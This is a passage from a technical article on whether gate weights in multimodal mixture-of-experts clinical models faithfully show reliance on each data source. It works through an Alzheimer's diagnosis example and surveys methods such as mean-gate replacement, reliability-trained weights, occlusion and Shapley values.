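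Deleting the MRI term instead, without changing the other weights, lowers the score to 0.30, a drop equal to the MRI contribution. This is equivalent to replacing the MRI expert with one that always outputs even odds, while rescaling is equivalent to replacing it with one that outputs the weighted average of the others. Both are calculations on the experts' outputs, and their results may differ from what the model would compute if someone replaced the scan itself.

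### What counts as a contribution of zero

Even odds are not always a sensible starting point. Suppose that only 20 per cent of the patients in the training data had Alzheimer's disease. An expert that had learned nothing about individual patients would then output log-odds of about −1.39, and the 71-year-old's MRI score of 0.2 would be clear evidence for the disease. Because the weights sum to one, the prediction can be rewritten around any reference score r:

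y = r + Σₖ wₖ (fₖ − r)

With r = −1.39, the contributions are 0.95 for MRI, 1.02 for PET and −0.16 for clinical data. MRI is now almost level with PET, and clinical data come last. The model and the prediction are the same as before, and only the reference has changed.

The choice is easy to overlook when experts output probabilities. The three experts' scores correspond to probabilities of 0.55, 0.88 and 0.05. A model that averaged these with the same weights would also arrive at about 0.60, but the products would be 0.33 for MRI, 0.26 for PET and 0.005 for clinical data. MRI then appears to contribute the most and the strong clinical evidence against the disease almost nothing, because each probability is measured from zero, which means certainty that she is healthy. Measuring from 0.5 instead gives 0.03, 0.11 and −0.05, which restores the order in the table. A chart of contributions should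 therefore include the reference point as well as the units.

### Different weights with the same contributions

Suppose another model gives the same patient weights of 0.25 for MRI, 0.375 for PET and 0.375 for clinical data, while its experts output 0.48, 1.6 and −0.8. The contributions are again 0.12, 0.60 and −0.30, and the probability is again 0.60, but MRI now has the smallest weight instead of the largest. Neither the prediction nor the contributions can show which set of weights is right.

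There are infinitely many such sets. Choose any positive number aₖ for each expert and let D = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ. Then define

w′ₖ = aₖwₖ / D and f′ₖ = D fₖ / aₖ

The new weights are positive and sum to one. The factors aₖ and D cancel in each product, so w′ₖf′ₖ = wₖfₖ. In the example, aₖ is 1 for MRI, 3 for PET and 9 for clinical data, so D = 2.4. The change to the gate is small: adding the logarithm of aₖ to each raw score produces the new weights.

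For one patient, this rescaling is always exact. Across a whole model, D may differ between patients because it depends on the weights, so the new experts may have to multiply their scores by a different number for each patient. They can rescale exactly in two situations. If the weights are the same for every patient, D is a constant. If the experts receive the features that the gate uses, as they do in I2MoE, a sufficiently flexible expert can compute D.

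Single-modality experts usually cannot use D. The best they can do is replace it with a constant c, which makes the new score y′ = (c/D) y. With c = 2.4, a patient whose original weights were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would have D = 5.6, so the new model would multiply their score by 0.43. A probability of 0.73 would become 0.61. The rescaling is only approximate, but c/D is always positive, so no score changes sign and the contributions keep the same proportions. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, the two models give every patient the same diagnosis and therefore have the same accuracy, even though their probabilities differ.

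*On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) proves that, for one family of mixtures, the division between gate and experts is unique except for shifting the gate's parameters equally for all experts, which does not change the weights. The proof requires experts of a fixed mathematical form, which rules out the rescaling above. For example, a linear expert multiplied by a varying D is no longer linear.

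Even a unique division between gate and expert may be very hard to learn. In *On Least Square Estimation in Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts*, Nguyen, Ho and Rinaldo (2024) show that four times as many training cases roughly halve the error of the whole prediction. For linear experts, the error in the experts shrinks more slowly than any power of the number of cases, and possibly only with its logarithm. In that worst case, a model trained on a thousand cases would need a million to halve the error in its experts. The same slow rates apply to simple neural experts if one of them ignores its input, but otherwise experts with common activation functions such as the sigmoid can be learned much faster. The paper assumes that every expert receives the same input and that a mixture of this kind generated the data, so its rates don't carry over directly to a clinical cohort. It does show that a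 model can predict well with far fewer cases than it needs to determine which part of a product belongs to the gate.

Putting the experts' scores on a common scale partly solves this problem. Liu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*, faced the same problem when deleting feature channels with small scaling factors from image networks. They point out that such a factor is not meaningful on its own, because a network can shrink it and enlarge the neighbouring parameters without changing the result. They therefore used the factors that follow a normalising step, which fixes the spread of each channel's values. After they deleted 70 per cent of the channels in one network and trained it further, its error was 6.20 per cent, compared with 6.34 per cent before. The further training may have repaired some of the damage, but the factors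 evidently helped to find channels that the network could do without.

For a gated classifier, the equivalent is to multiply each gate weight by the standard deviation of that expert's scores across patients. If the standard deviations were 0.5 for MRI, 1.5 for PET and 2.0 for clinical data, the scaled weights would be 0.30, 0.45 and 0.20. Rescaling with constant c = 2.4 would not change these values, because the standard deviations would change in the opposite direction to the weights. A scaled weight describes how much an expert's score typically moves the prediction at that gate weight, but the expert's contribution for a particular patient still depends on that patient's score.

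Multiplying a gate weight by the feature's size helps only if the product enters the final sum. Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, used a gate to weight seven features of simulated brain recordings before they entered a neural network, whose later layers could undo any scaling. They compared the raw weights, and the weights times the features' sizes, with the accuracy lost when they retrained the model without each feature. For a softmax gate, the rank correlation was −0.21 for the raw weights and −0.56 for the products, so multiplying made the disagreement worse. Retraining does not measure a model's reliance on a feature, but these products were not contributions anyway, because they were not terms in the final sum.

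### Direct effects and effects through the gate

A contribution takes the gate's weights as given, although replacing a scan can shift them. The earlier equation for replacing the PET scan can be regrouped, for any modality j, into two effects, where x′ is again the record after the replacement:

y(x′) − y(x) = wⱼ(x) [fⱼ(x′ⱼ) − fⱼ(xⱼ)] + Σₖ [wₖ(x′) − wₖ(x)] fₖ(x′ₖ)

The first term is the direct effect, which is the modality's old weight times the change in its score. The sum is the effect through the gate. It multiplies the change in each expert's weight by that expert's score after the replacement, then adds the results.

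If replacing the 71-year-old's PET scan with a negative one lowers the PET score from 2.0 to −1.0 and changes the weights on MRI, PET and clinical data to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the direct effect is 0.3 × (−3.0) = −0.90. The effect through the gate is −0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 3.0 = −0.52, mostly because the weight has tripled on the clinical expert, whose score of −3.0 counts against the disease. The total score drops by 1.42 to −1.00, a probability of 0.27. A reader relying on PET's contribution of 0.60 would have expected less than half of this change. The split between the two effects depends on a convention, since using the new weights for the direct effect and the old scores for the gate effect would give −0.60 and −0.82, with the same total.

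A modality can determine the diagnosis even when its expert has a weight of zero. Suppose that a different gate gives the same patient weights of 0 for MRI, 0.7 for PET and 0.3 for clinical data. With the original scores, the total is 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5, and the model predicts Alzheimer's disease. If only the MRI scan is replaced and the gate changes the weights to 0, 0.5 and 0.5, the total becomes 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the prediction reverses. MRI's weight and contribution are zero in both cases, but changing the scan reversed the prediction by shifting weight from PET to clinical data. Softmax weights never reach exactly zero, but they can come very close, and a model that keeps only its top few experts sets the other weights to zero. NeuroMoE's gate apparently uses only clinical features, so only the clinical data can affect its predictions in this way.

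A small increase in expert k's raw gate score changes the prediction at a rate of wₖ(fₖ − y). For the patient in the table, this rate is −0.13 for MRI, 0.47 for PET and −0.34 for clinical data. A small increase in the MRI score therefore lowers her predicted probability of disease, and removing MRI raised it, because the MRI expert's output is below the overall prediction.

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) studies models whose coefficients depend on the input. It argues that these coefficients can be read as effects only if they are nearly the same for similar inputs, and that without this constraint the model is no easier to interpret than any other deep network. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) also warns that unconstrained internal values can give unstable interpretations. To test a gate, one can make small,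 realistic changes to a patient's data and check whether the weights stay nearly constant. If they do, the direct effect is a good approximation for changes of that size, but not necessarily for replacing a whole scan.

Some explanation methods deliberately leave out the effect through the gate. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) studied a common method for transformers that scores each input by multiplying it by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input. They found that the scores didn't add up to the output, partly because each input also affects the attention weights. They therefore treated the attention weights as constants when calculating the explanation. In tests that added or removed parts of the input, their explanations did better than existing methods on most tasks.

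Ali and colleagues note that this remedy gives no credit to an input that affects only the weights. This matters little when a transformer attends to its own input, because every token also supplies content for the weighted sum. It can matter a lot in a clinical model, where a modality may influence the prediction mainly or entirely through the gate, as the MRI scan did in the example with zero weight. Contributions calculated with fixed weights also omit influence through the gate.

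### When the two rankings agree

Take two experts i and j, where i has the larger weight. Ranking by weight and ranking by the size of the contribution agree on this pair if

wᵢ / wⱼ > |fⱼ| / |fᵢ|

The expert with less weight may have a stronger score, as long as its advantage in score is smaller than its disadvantage in weight. The full rankings agree if this holds for every pair. It always does when all the scores are equally strong, and when experts with more weight also have stronger scores. It is most likely to fail when the weights are nearly even, as they were on average in several of the clinical models, because a small difference in scores can then reverse the order. The scores in this condition are distances from the chosen reference, so whether the rankings agree may depend on which reference is used.

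For the 71-year-old, with even odds as the reference, PET ranks above clinical data by both weight and contribution, because it has three times the weight and the clinical score is only one and a half times as strong as the PET score. MRI has twice the weight of PET, but the PET score is ten times as strong as the MRI score, so PET contributes more. With these weights and an MRI score of 0.2, MRI would contribute most only if the PET score were between −0.4 and 0.4 and the clinical score between −1.2 and 1.2.

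## How training shapes the weights, and whether they vary between patients

The gate weights in the 71-year-old's example are invented, but in a real model they come from training. Designers normally train the gate and the experts together, with the sole goal of predicting the diagnosis well, so training does not reward weights for explaining a prediction.

### What the gate learns from each patient

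During training, the model predicts the diagnosis of patients whose true diagnosis is on record, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. With the usual error measure for a yes-or-no diagnosis, each patient pushes the raw gate score of expert k up or down in proportion to

(t − p) wₖ (fₖ − y)

Here t is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, p is the predicted probability, and y is the total score. The rest of the expression, wₖ(fₖ − y), is the rate at which the prediction changes with a raw gate score, as given in the previous section.

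If the 71-year-old does have Alzheimer's disease, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a predicted probability of 0.60 give pushes of −0.05 for MRI, 0.19 for PET and −0.14 for clinical data. Training raises the raw score for PET because the PET expert's output is higher than the overall prediction, and so closer to the true diagnosis. If she were healthy, all three signs would reverse. The gate therefore learns which expert would have brought the prediction closer to the true diagnosis, not how much the model relies on the PET scan.

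The same formula shows how an expert can fall out of use. The training signals that reach the expert and its raw gate score are both proportional to its weight. An expert with a weight of 0.01 receives a thirtieth of the signal it would receive with a weight of 0.3, so it learns little and its weight is unlikely to recover. This problem, called expert collapse, may be why all but two or three experts ended up with weights near zero in the 1991 vowel experiments.

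### Penalties that even out or concentrate the weights

Designers often add a penalty to the training objective to keep all the experts in use. In NeuroMoE, the Parkinson's model, Raza and colleagues penalise uneven use, which pushes the average weight of each of the four experts towards 0.25. A gate could satisfy this penalty perfectly by giving every patient four weights of 0.25, or by giving each expert nearly all the weight for a different quarter of the patients. The paper reports nearly even averages, which either kind of gate could produce.

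MREF-AD, the Alzheimer's model with 29 experts, has a penalty that works in the opposite direction. Zhuang and colleagues train it to reduce

L = C + 0.11 H + 0.06 S

C is the ordinary loss for wrong diagnoses. H is the entropy of a patient's weights, −Σ gₘ log gₘ, averaged over patients. It is largest when the weights are equal. S is the sum of the similarities between the outputs of every pair of experts.

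With 29 equal weights, H is 3.37. If three experts share all the weight equally, H falls to 1.10 and the total loss falls by about 0.25. A model that gives all three diagnoses the same probability has an ordinary loss of 1.10, so the penalty favors concentrated weights considerably. It does so for every patient, whether or not the evidence of disease is confined to a few brain regions. A chart with a few tall bars and many short ones is therefore partly a product of this penalty.

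The similarity term raises the loss when experts agree. There are 406 pairs of experts, so if the code follows the printed formula, complete agreement would add about 24 to the loss, far more than any other term. Even when every region of a patient's brain points to Alzheimer's disease, training pushes some experts towards other diagnoses, and the gate then has to give those experts little weight. A low weight on a region may therefore result from this penalty rather than from a lack of evidence in the region.

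Two further settings affect the weights. Before the softmax, the model divides the raw scores by a temperature, which falls from 0.71 to 0.56 early in training. At 0.56, an expert whose raw score is 1 higher than another's gets six times as much weight, compared with 2.7 times at a temperature of 1. The gate can compensate by learning smaller raw scores, so the net effect is hard to predict. The other setting is the random noise in the raw scores, which should prevent the gate from settling on a poor set of experts. The noise typically changes a weight by about 3 per cent of its value, so a patient's chart would look almost the same even if the software left the noise on after training.

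Zhuang and colleagues used an automated search to choose the best-performing combination of these values. Another combination might diagnose almost as well and produce visibly different charts. Someone assessing such a model can retrain it with each penalty halved or removed. If the weights change a lot while accuracy stays the same, the penalty explains the weights better than the patients' data do.

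### Experts that lose their roles and weights that follow noise

Further training can also change what an expert has learned. In *Expert Collapse and Compositional Failure in Simple Multimodal MoE*, Ticinovic and Han (2026) built a model with one expert for images and one for text. They first forced the experts to specialise by training them on a single kind of data, then fine-tuned the model with a standard multimodal loss. The experts learned to represent whole objects, such as cars, but did not link them to attributes such as colour. Fine-tuning then overwrote this specialisation, leaving the model's internal representations grouped only by modality, no longer by concept. Ticinovic and Han attribute this to expert collapse within the model's layers. They also note that penalties for using experts unevenly conflict with specialisation and can leave experts redundant.

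Their experts are parts of transformer layers, so the result doesn't carry over directly to NeuroMoE, where an MRI expert can receive only MRI. It is more relevant to models whose experts all receive every modality, and to models whose designers train the experts separately before combining them. A name that described an expert accurately after the first stage of training may no longer do so after the last, so any check of what an expert does should use the final model.

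Even when the experts keep their roles, the gate may weight them badly. In *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning*, Shim, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tested an existing gated network, NetGated, on recognising six activities, such as walking and sitting, from nine smartphone sensor signals. They replaced eight of the nine signals with random noise and examined the weight on one of the nine, an acceleration signal. A good gate would give this signal a low weight when it was noise and a high one when it was the only clean signal. NetGated's weights had a peak around 0.4 when the signal was noise, and many were low when it was clean.

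Shim and colleagues call such weights unstable, meaning that they do not consistently follow a signal's importance from case to case. The problem would not have been apparent from the accuracy figures. With one clean signal, NetGated reached 62.9 per cent, slightly better than a similar network without a gate (62.1). On a second task, identifying drivers from vehicle data, it did worse than the ungated network when only 5 of 15 signals were clean (62.2 against 65.4).

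### Two checks on a trained gate

The first check is how much each modality's weight varies between patients. It requires only the standard deviation of that weight across patients the model did not see in training. If the standard deviation is close to zero for every modality, the gate has learned a static prior, meaning it gives nearly the same weights to everybody. Those weights cannot support the claim that the model relied mostly on PET "for this patient", because they would be nearly the same for any other patient.

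Under a static prior, where the gate gives every patient the same weights, each source's contribution still differs between patients because the experts' scores differ. The contributions are also easier to interpret, because a patient's data can't affect the prediction by changing the weights.

Gate weights can vary from case to case while their ranking stays almost the same. *Semantic Context-aware mOdality fUsion Transformer (SCOUT)* (2026) describes a model that writes pathology reports and uses a gate to weight three representations of the tissue. Across the test cases, the weights were mostly 0.5 to 0.6 for small image patches, 0.25 to 0.31 for diagnostic concepts and 0.14 to 0.22 for the slide as a whole. These ranges don't overlap, so the ranking was the same in nearly every case. The values are averages over all the words in a report, which may hide variation within it. The paper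 advises against reading them as causal explanations of individual predictions.

The second check, mean-gate replacement, shows whether the variation matters to the model. The tester calculates the average weight of each expert over the training set, w̄ₖ, uses these averages for every patient instead of the gate's own weights, and measures the change in performance. In a model that weights finished scores, the change for one patient is

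y − ȳ = Σₖ (wₖ − w̄ₖ) fₖ

where ȳ is the score with average weights. If the averages were 0.4 for MRI, 0.4 for PET and 0.2 for clinical data, the 71-year-old's score would fall from 0.42 to 0.28 and her probability of disease from 0.60 to 0.57.

The differences wₖ − w̄ₖ add up to zero, so mean-gate replacement has no effect on a patient for whom all the experts output the same score, even if that patient's weights are far from the mean. The tester should therefore measure the spread of the weights first. If the replacement changes nothing, the spread shows whether the weights were constant or varied without affecting the result. The tester should also record how far each patient's prediction moves, because improvements for some patients can cancel out errors for others in the overall performance.

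Comparing the gated model with a second model trained to use the same weights for every patient shows whether the task requires weights that vary, whereas mean-gate replacement shows whether an existing model depends on them. *Multimodal Fusion Methods for Whole-Slide Images and Clinical Data* (2026), on inflammatory bowel disease, includes a version of this second model among 15 ways of combining the data. It applies a single learned weight to the modalities' scores.

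### A static gate and a varying gate in prostate MRI

In *Backbone-Conditional Behavior of Modality Gating in Multi-Modal Prostate MRI Segmentation*, Shu, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied both checks to models that outline prostate cancers. They used 1,500 MRI studies, of which 404 showed a cancer serious enough to need treatment. Each study has three kinds of image, one T2-weighted and two based on diffusion (HBV and ADC). The gate gives each kind of image one weight, which multiplies the internal features for that kind. The model then combines the weighted features and passes them to a larger network, the backbone, which produces the outline.

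The researchers compared two backbones, nnU-Net, which applies small filters across the image, and Mamba, which processes the image as a sequence. They trained 180 models with different combinations of components and analysed the gates of 30. These included 15 models per backbone, from three training runs on each of five divisions of the data. All 30 used modality dropout, which randomly blanks out one kind of image during training.

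| | nnU-Net | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Average weights (T2-weighted, HBV, ADC) | 0.52, 0.26, 0.22 | 0.47, 0.30, 0.23 |
| Standard deviation of the weights across cases | 0.0033 | 0.0365 |
| Loss of ranking score after mean-gate replacement | 0.001 | 0.036 |
| Loss of specificity | −0.001 | 0.084 |
| Loss of overlap with the true outline | 0.000 | 0.043 |

The ranking score measures how well a model detects cancers, and specificity is the share of cancer-free studies it classifies correctly. Both measures and the overlap run from 0 to 1.

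The gates on nnU-Net were static priors, with weights that hardly varied between patients. Replacing these weights with averages changed the ranking score by less than 0.01 in all 15 models. The weights on Mamba varied about 11 times as much, and even the least variable Mamba gate varied more than the most variable one on nnU-Net. Replacing the Mamba weights with averages made the outlines worse in all 15 models. The effect on the ranking score was less consistent, with a standard deviation between models (0.038) as large as the average effect.

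The average weights are similar on both backbones, so averages alone, which are all that many papers report, could not have shown which gates were static. Even on Mamba, the weights vary only modestly between patients. The two largest average weights differ by 0.17, more than four times the standard deviation, so the T2-weighted images probably had the largest weight for most patients. Yet Shu and colleagues say the diffusion images carry the dominant signal of serious cancer under the standard reading guidelines.

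Mean-gate replacement shows that the Mamba models depend on the variation in their weights, but not that the gate improves the design. A model can learn to depend on varying weights even if it would have done just as well without them. With the gate and modality dropout, Mamba's ranking score rose from 0.649 to 0.672, but a smaller set of runs with modality dropout alone reached 0.671. Adding both to nnU-Net lowered its score from 0.736 to 0.700, which is still higher than the score of any Mamba configuration.

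Shu and colleagues suggest that the gate is redundant on nnU-Net because its filters already learn to weight each kind of image separately, while Mamba has no such mechanism. They didn't test this explanation. It fits the ungated nnU-Net better than the gated one, where the gate combines the three kinds of image before they reach the backbone.

They also conclude that the Mamba gates respond to the quality of each image, but the replacement test shows only that variation in the gate weights is useful. To show that the weights follow image quality, one would have to degrade one kind of image and check that its weight falls.

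Even when variation in the gate weights improves performance, the weights may not faithfully show how much the model relies on each source. Suppose the gate in the Alzheimer's example learns to give PET more weight whenever the cognitive score is low, and this improves the model's diagnoses. Mean-gate replacement would then lower performance, so the gate would pass both checks. But a patient's PET weight would be high because of the low cognitive score, and the scan would contribute almost nothing if the PET expert's score were close to zero.

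The study is about outlining tumours rather than diagnosing patients, and its three kinds of image come from the same examination. A gate over PET scans, blood tests and notes could behave differently, so the study's standard deviations are not thresholds for other models. The checks need no retraining and are easy to repeat on any gated classifier.

### Agreement between training runs

Training starts from random parameters and usually goes through the patients in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Retraining the same model on the same data with a different seed gives every patient a second set of gate weights, which may differ from the first even if the predictions are almost identical.

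Suppose one training run gives three patients PET weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and another run with a different seed gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The average and spread are the same in both runs, and both gates might pass the mean-gate test. But PET gets the most weight for the first patient in one run and for the second patient in the other. The PET weight a doctor sees for either of these patients would therefore depend on which seed the developers chose.

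A simple measure of agreement between two runs is the correlation of each modality's weight across patients. Counting how often the runs give the largest weight to the same modality can be misleading, because two static priors may agree on every patient without distinguishing between any of them. The correlation is also of little use for a static prior, because the small remaining differences between patients may be mostly noise, so agreement is worth checking only after the weights have been found to vary substantially between patients.

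If the weights differ between runs but the contributions match, the runs differ only in how they divide each product between gate and expert, as in the rescaling example of the previous section, and it is better to report the contributions. If the contributions also differ, the two models may have reached similar predictions in different ways. Each set of weights could still be faithful to its own model, but neither would be a stable fact about the patient. Even when the weights match across runs, they may not be faithful, because every run has the same architecture and penalties and may repeat the same distortion.

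Shu and colleagues trained their models with three seeds, so they could have checked whether the same patients received high weights for the same kind of image in different runs. They report how much the weights vary within each model, but not this comparison.

### Training the weights towards reliability

Some researchers define what a weight should represent before they train or calculate it. The weight can then be tested against that definition, but the definitions differ. Some use reliability, which is how accurate or noise-free a modality's information is for a given patient. Others use confidence, which is the probability an expert assigns to its own prediction. If the clinic had mistakenly entered another patient's test results for the 71-year-old, her clinical data would be unreliable, but the clinical expert would still assign a 95 per cent probability to her not having the disease.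 Neither quantity measures how much the whole model relies on the clinical data.

Shim and colleagues train the gate's weights to reflect each sensor's reliability. During training, a separate branch for each sensor predicts the activity from that sensor alone. If the branch makes a large error on a case, the sensor's target weight for that case is low, and a penalty pulls the gate's weight towards the target. In one version, a fixed formula converts errors into targets. In another, a small network learns the conversion, constrained so that a larger error never raises a sensor's target. Calculating the error requires the true activity, so the researchers remove these branches after training, and the gate has to estimate reliability from the sensor data.

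With the fixed formula, the weight on the acceleration signal mostly stayed between 0.06 and 0.10 when the signal was noise and between 0.33 and 0.45 when it was the only clean one. Accuracy with one clean signal was 62.9 per cent for NetGated, 67.1 per cent with the fixed formula and 69.6 per cent with the learned conversion. Part of the gain came from training the single-sensor branches, which share layers with the main model, and this step alone brought accuracy to 65.7 per cent.

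These weights are clearly better indicators of reliability than NetGated's, but they are still relative. Even in cases with one clean signal, the eight noise signals together received more than half the weight. The target also depends on how well each sensor performs on its own. A modality that is informative only in combination with another, as the cell graph sometimes seemed to be in the brain tumour models, would get a low target even if the combined prediction depended heavily on it.

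### Weights based on confidence

The simplest confidence weight is the probability that an expert gives to its most likely diagnosis. *Multimodal Fusion Methods for Whole-Slide Images and Clinical Data* also includes this rule, which requires no trained gate. For the 71-year-old, these probabilities are 0.55 for MRI, 0.88 for PET and 0.95 for clinical data. Scaled to sum to one, they give weights of 0.23, 0.37 and 0.40, and her probability of disease falls from 0.60 to 0.40. With two possible diagnoses, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so even an expert that has learned nothing gets at least half as much weight as any other.

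A confident expert can also be wrong. *Multimodal Dynamics* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by using the probability that an expert gives to the true diagnosis. If the 71-year-old does have Alzheimer's disease, this value is only 0.05 for the clinical expert, even though its confidence is 0.95. A new patient's true diagnosis is not available, so a small network for each modality learns to estimate the value from that modality's features. The value is closer to reliability than confidence is, because it depends on whether the expert is right.

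The estimates are easier to interpret than softmax weights because they don't have to sum to one and each depends only on its own modality, so a new PET scan cannot change the weight on MRI. Anyone with labelled test data can also compare an estimate with the probability the expert gave to the true diagnosis. Han and colleagues show how the estimates vary between patients, but not how accurate they are.

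The method was tested on four medical datasets, each with 351 to 875 samples and three kinds of molecular data. Compared with simply joining the features, the modality weights raised accuracy from 81.5 to 86.9 per cent for breast cancer subtypes and from 78.4 to 83.8 per cent for Alzheimer's disease. The gains were smaller for glioma grade and for kidney cancer type, where simple joining was already 99.2 per cent accurate. But the weights multiply features that then enter another classifier, which can undo the weighting. A weight of 0.9 on gene expression therefore means that gene expression alone would probably support the right answer, but it doesn't measure how much the final prediction relied on it.

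### Weights calculated from feature attributions

In *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition*, Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar (2026) calculate the weights from explanations of the experts' predictions. They train seven experts to recognise emotions from text, voice and face, one for each modality and each combination of modalities. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, divides each expert's prediction among its input features. The researchers reduce the sizes of these attributions to one number per expert and use a softmax to convert the seven numbers into weights.

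The weights depend almost entirely on how the attributions are reduced to a single value for each expert. With the mean or median, all seven experts had nearly equal weights. With the sum, the expert that used all three modalities had the largest weight in every test case. This expert has 2,048 features, against 512 to 768 for the single-modality experts, so its sum has more terms. The sum gave better predictions than the mean (an F-score of 0.596 against 0.567), but it only matched a single classifier trained on all the features together.

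Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar conclude that the gain comes mainly from including experts that combine modalities, and that their gate should not be described as adapting strongly to each case.

The target is also a problem because attributions within an expert describe what drives that expert, not what drives the whole model. The method ignores the signs of these attributions, so an expert would get a high weight even if one feature added 2 to its score and another subtracted 2, canceling out.

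### Weights based on measured dependence

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion*, come closest to using reliance itself. They drop one modality, record how much the model's output changes, and scale the results so that the dependence values of two modalities add up to 2. A separate network estimates how noisy each modality is, after learning to recognise noise that the researchers had added. If α is the dependence on a modality and ρ its estimated noise, the weights of two modalities have the ratio

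w₁ / w₂ = (ρ₂ α₂) / (ρ₁ α₁)

A modality therefore gets less weight if the model depends on it more. Wei and colleagues designed the weights this way to correct an imbalance, because a network often learns to use the easier modality and neglects the other. On video clips of people expressing emotions, dependence was 1.6 for sound and 0.4 for the picture. With no added noise, the final weights were about 0.2 for sound and 0.8 for the picture. Someone who read these weights as reliance would think the model relied mostly on the picture, although its measured dependence on sound was four times as high.

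The paper describes a modality's effective strength as its weight times its dependence. This product is 0.32 for both sound and picture, so the weights are meant to balance the two. Leaving out this correction lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 3.4 percentage points on three datasets with added noise. The dependence values are more useful as an explanation than the weights, but they describe the model before the correction. To find out what the corrected model relies on, a tester has to measure dependence again with the new weights in place.

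Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their method may mistake rare examples for noisy ones. Examples from uncommon classes can appear uncertain just because the training data contains few of them, so a good scan from a patient with a rare disease could get a low weight.

### Models designed to output contributions

Two recent clinical methods aim to provide contributions directly. One, presented in *Quantifying contributions within multimodal fusion for clinical decisions* (2026) from the University of Oxford, combines image measurements with clinical data to screen for developmental dysplasia of the hip, a condition in which the joint does not form normally. The method gives a contribution for each input, and hence for each modality. The researchers report that it classifies patients at least as well as established methods, and they describe the contributions as reliably associated with the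 model's decisions. Showing that a contribution equals reliance would still require replacing the image measurements or the clinical data and checking that the prediction changes by the stated amount.

*Conditional Evidence Reconstruction and Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Diagnosis* (2026) instead combines the predictions of several branches, using weights that take reliability into account, and derives each modality's contribution from the mixture. With three modalities there are seven branches: one for each modality, one for each pair and one for all three. Four of these branches use more than one modality, so the contributions also depend on the rule for dividing their credit, as with the synergy experts.

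## Measuring reliance without using the gate

A tester can measure reliance without looking at the gate by changing a patient's data and running the trained model again. Because this requires only the model's inputs and outputs, it works for every design described so far, including those whose experts receive all the modalities. The methods differ in what they replace, how many runs they need and how they divide credit for a prediction among the modalities. Researchers often retrain the model without a modality for the same purpose, but this measures how well a new model can perform without that modality, rather than how much the original model relies on it.

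### Replacing one modality at a time

The simplest method is to run the model on the complete record, replace one modality with a reference input, run the model again and note the change in log-odds. For a model with three modalities, this takes four runs per patient and no additional training. The gate also receives the altered record, so the change in log-odds includes any effect through the gate weights.

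Replacing one modality at a time can miss information that two modalities share, and can count an effect twice if it needs both, as with the redundancy and synergy experts. The results are therefore not shares of the prediction. For the 71-year-old, with the remaining weights rescaled, the effects of having each modality are −0.33 for MRI, 0.68 for PET and −0.38 for clinical data. These add up to −0.03, but her score is 0.42. Also replacing modalities in pairs will reveal most overlaps.

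### Occluding parts of a modality

Replacing a whole scan does not show which part of it mattered. Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are you looking at?*, instead hide one part of a modality at a time, such as a patch of an image, a word or a single entry in a table. They fill a hidden patch with the image's average pixel value and a hidden number with its average over the dataset. The contribution of modality i is

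mᵢ = dᵢ / Σⱼ dⱼ, where dᵢ is the average over patients of Σₗ |p − pᵢₗ|

Here p is the model's output for the complete record, and pᵢₗ is its output with part l of modality i hidden. If the model has several outputs, the absolute differences are summed over all of them.

Gapp and colleagues applied the method to three clinical tasks. The first was detecting 14 chest findings from 3,677 pairs of X-rays and reports. The second was detecting 14 eye findings from 16,266 retinal photographs and seven items of patient data, such as age and insulin use. The third was predicting the time to relapse for 444 people with head and neck cancer, from the tumour's outline on CT and nine items of patient data. The table gives the image's share first and the share of the text or patient data second.

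| Model | Chest | Eye | Head and neck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet and simple network | 0.59 : 0.41 | 0.92 : 0.08 | 0.65 : 0.35 |
| Vision transformer and simple network | 0.02 : 0.98 | 0.67 : 0.33 | 0.00 : 1.00 |
| ResNet and language model | 0.18 : 0.82 | – | – |
| Vision transformer and language model | 0.13 : 0.87 | – | – |

ResNet and the vision transformer are two kinds of image network. On the chest task, the two models in the top rows performed about equally well, with AUCs of 0.892 and 0.904. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients with a finding above those without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the image accounted for more than half the total in one model and almost none of it in the other. Reliance is a property of the trained model and can't be predicted from the disease and the data alone.

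The researchers also show the split for single patients. The vision transformer with the language model correctly labelled one chest X-ray "support devices", with a split of 0.24 for the image and 0.76 for the report. This split covers all 14 outputs, not just the support devices output. The word "catheter" had the smallest average effect of any word across the outputs, but the largest effect on the support devices output. Someone explaining a particular diagnosis should therefore measure changes in that diagnosis's output alone.

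Adding up the sizes of the changes causes further problems. If hiding one half of a scan raises the score by 1 and hiding the other half lowers it by 1, the total is 2, even though hiding the whole scan may change nothing. If a tumour is visible in two patches, hiding either one alone may have no effect, and the total then omits the model's reliance on the tumour. Gapp and colleagues warn that using very small patches underestimates the image's contribution, and that their method does not model interactions between modalities. The shares also sum to one however strongly or weakly the model responds to its inputs.

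The method needs one run per part. With the 196 patches that the researchers used for chest X-rays, a patient with a 40-word report would take 237 runs.

### Shapley values with modalities as players

The Shapley value takes overlap into account because, as in the synergy example, it is an average over all orders of adding the modalities. Let v(S) be the model's score when only the modalities in the set S are present. With K modalities, the Shapley value of modality k is

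φₖ = Σ_S [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S with k) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain k, and |S| is the number of modalities in S.

For the 71-year-old, suppose that the weights are rescaled to sum to one over the modalities present, and that the score is 0 when none is present. This gives eight scores:

| Modalities present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| MRI | 0.20 |
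| PET | 2.00 |
| Clinical data | −3.00 |
| MRI and PET | 0.80 |
| MRI and clinical data | −0.26 |
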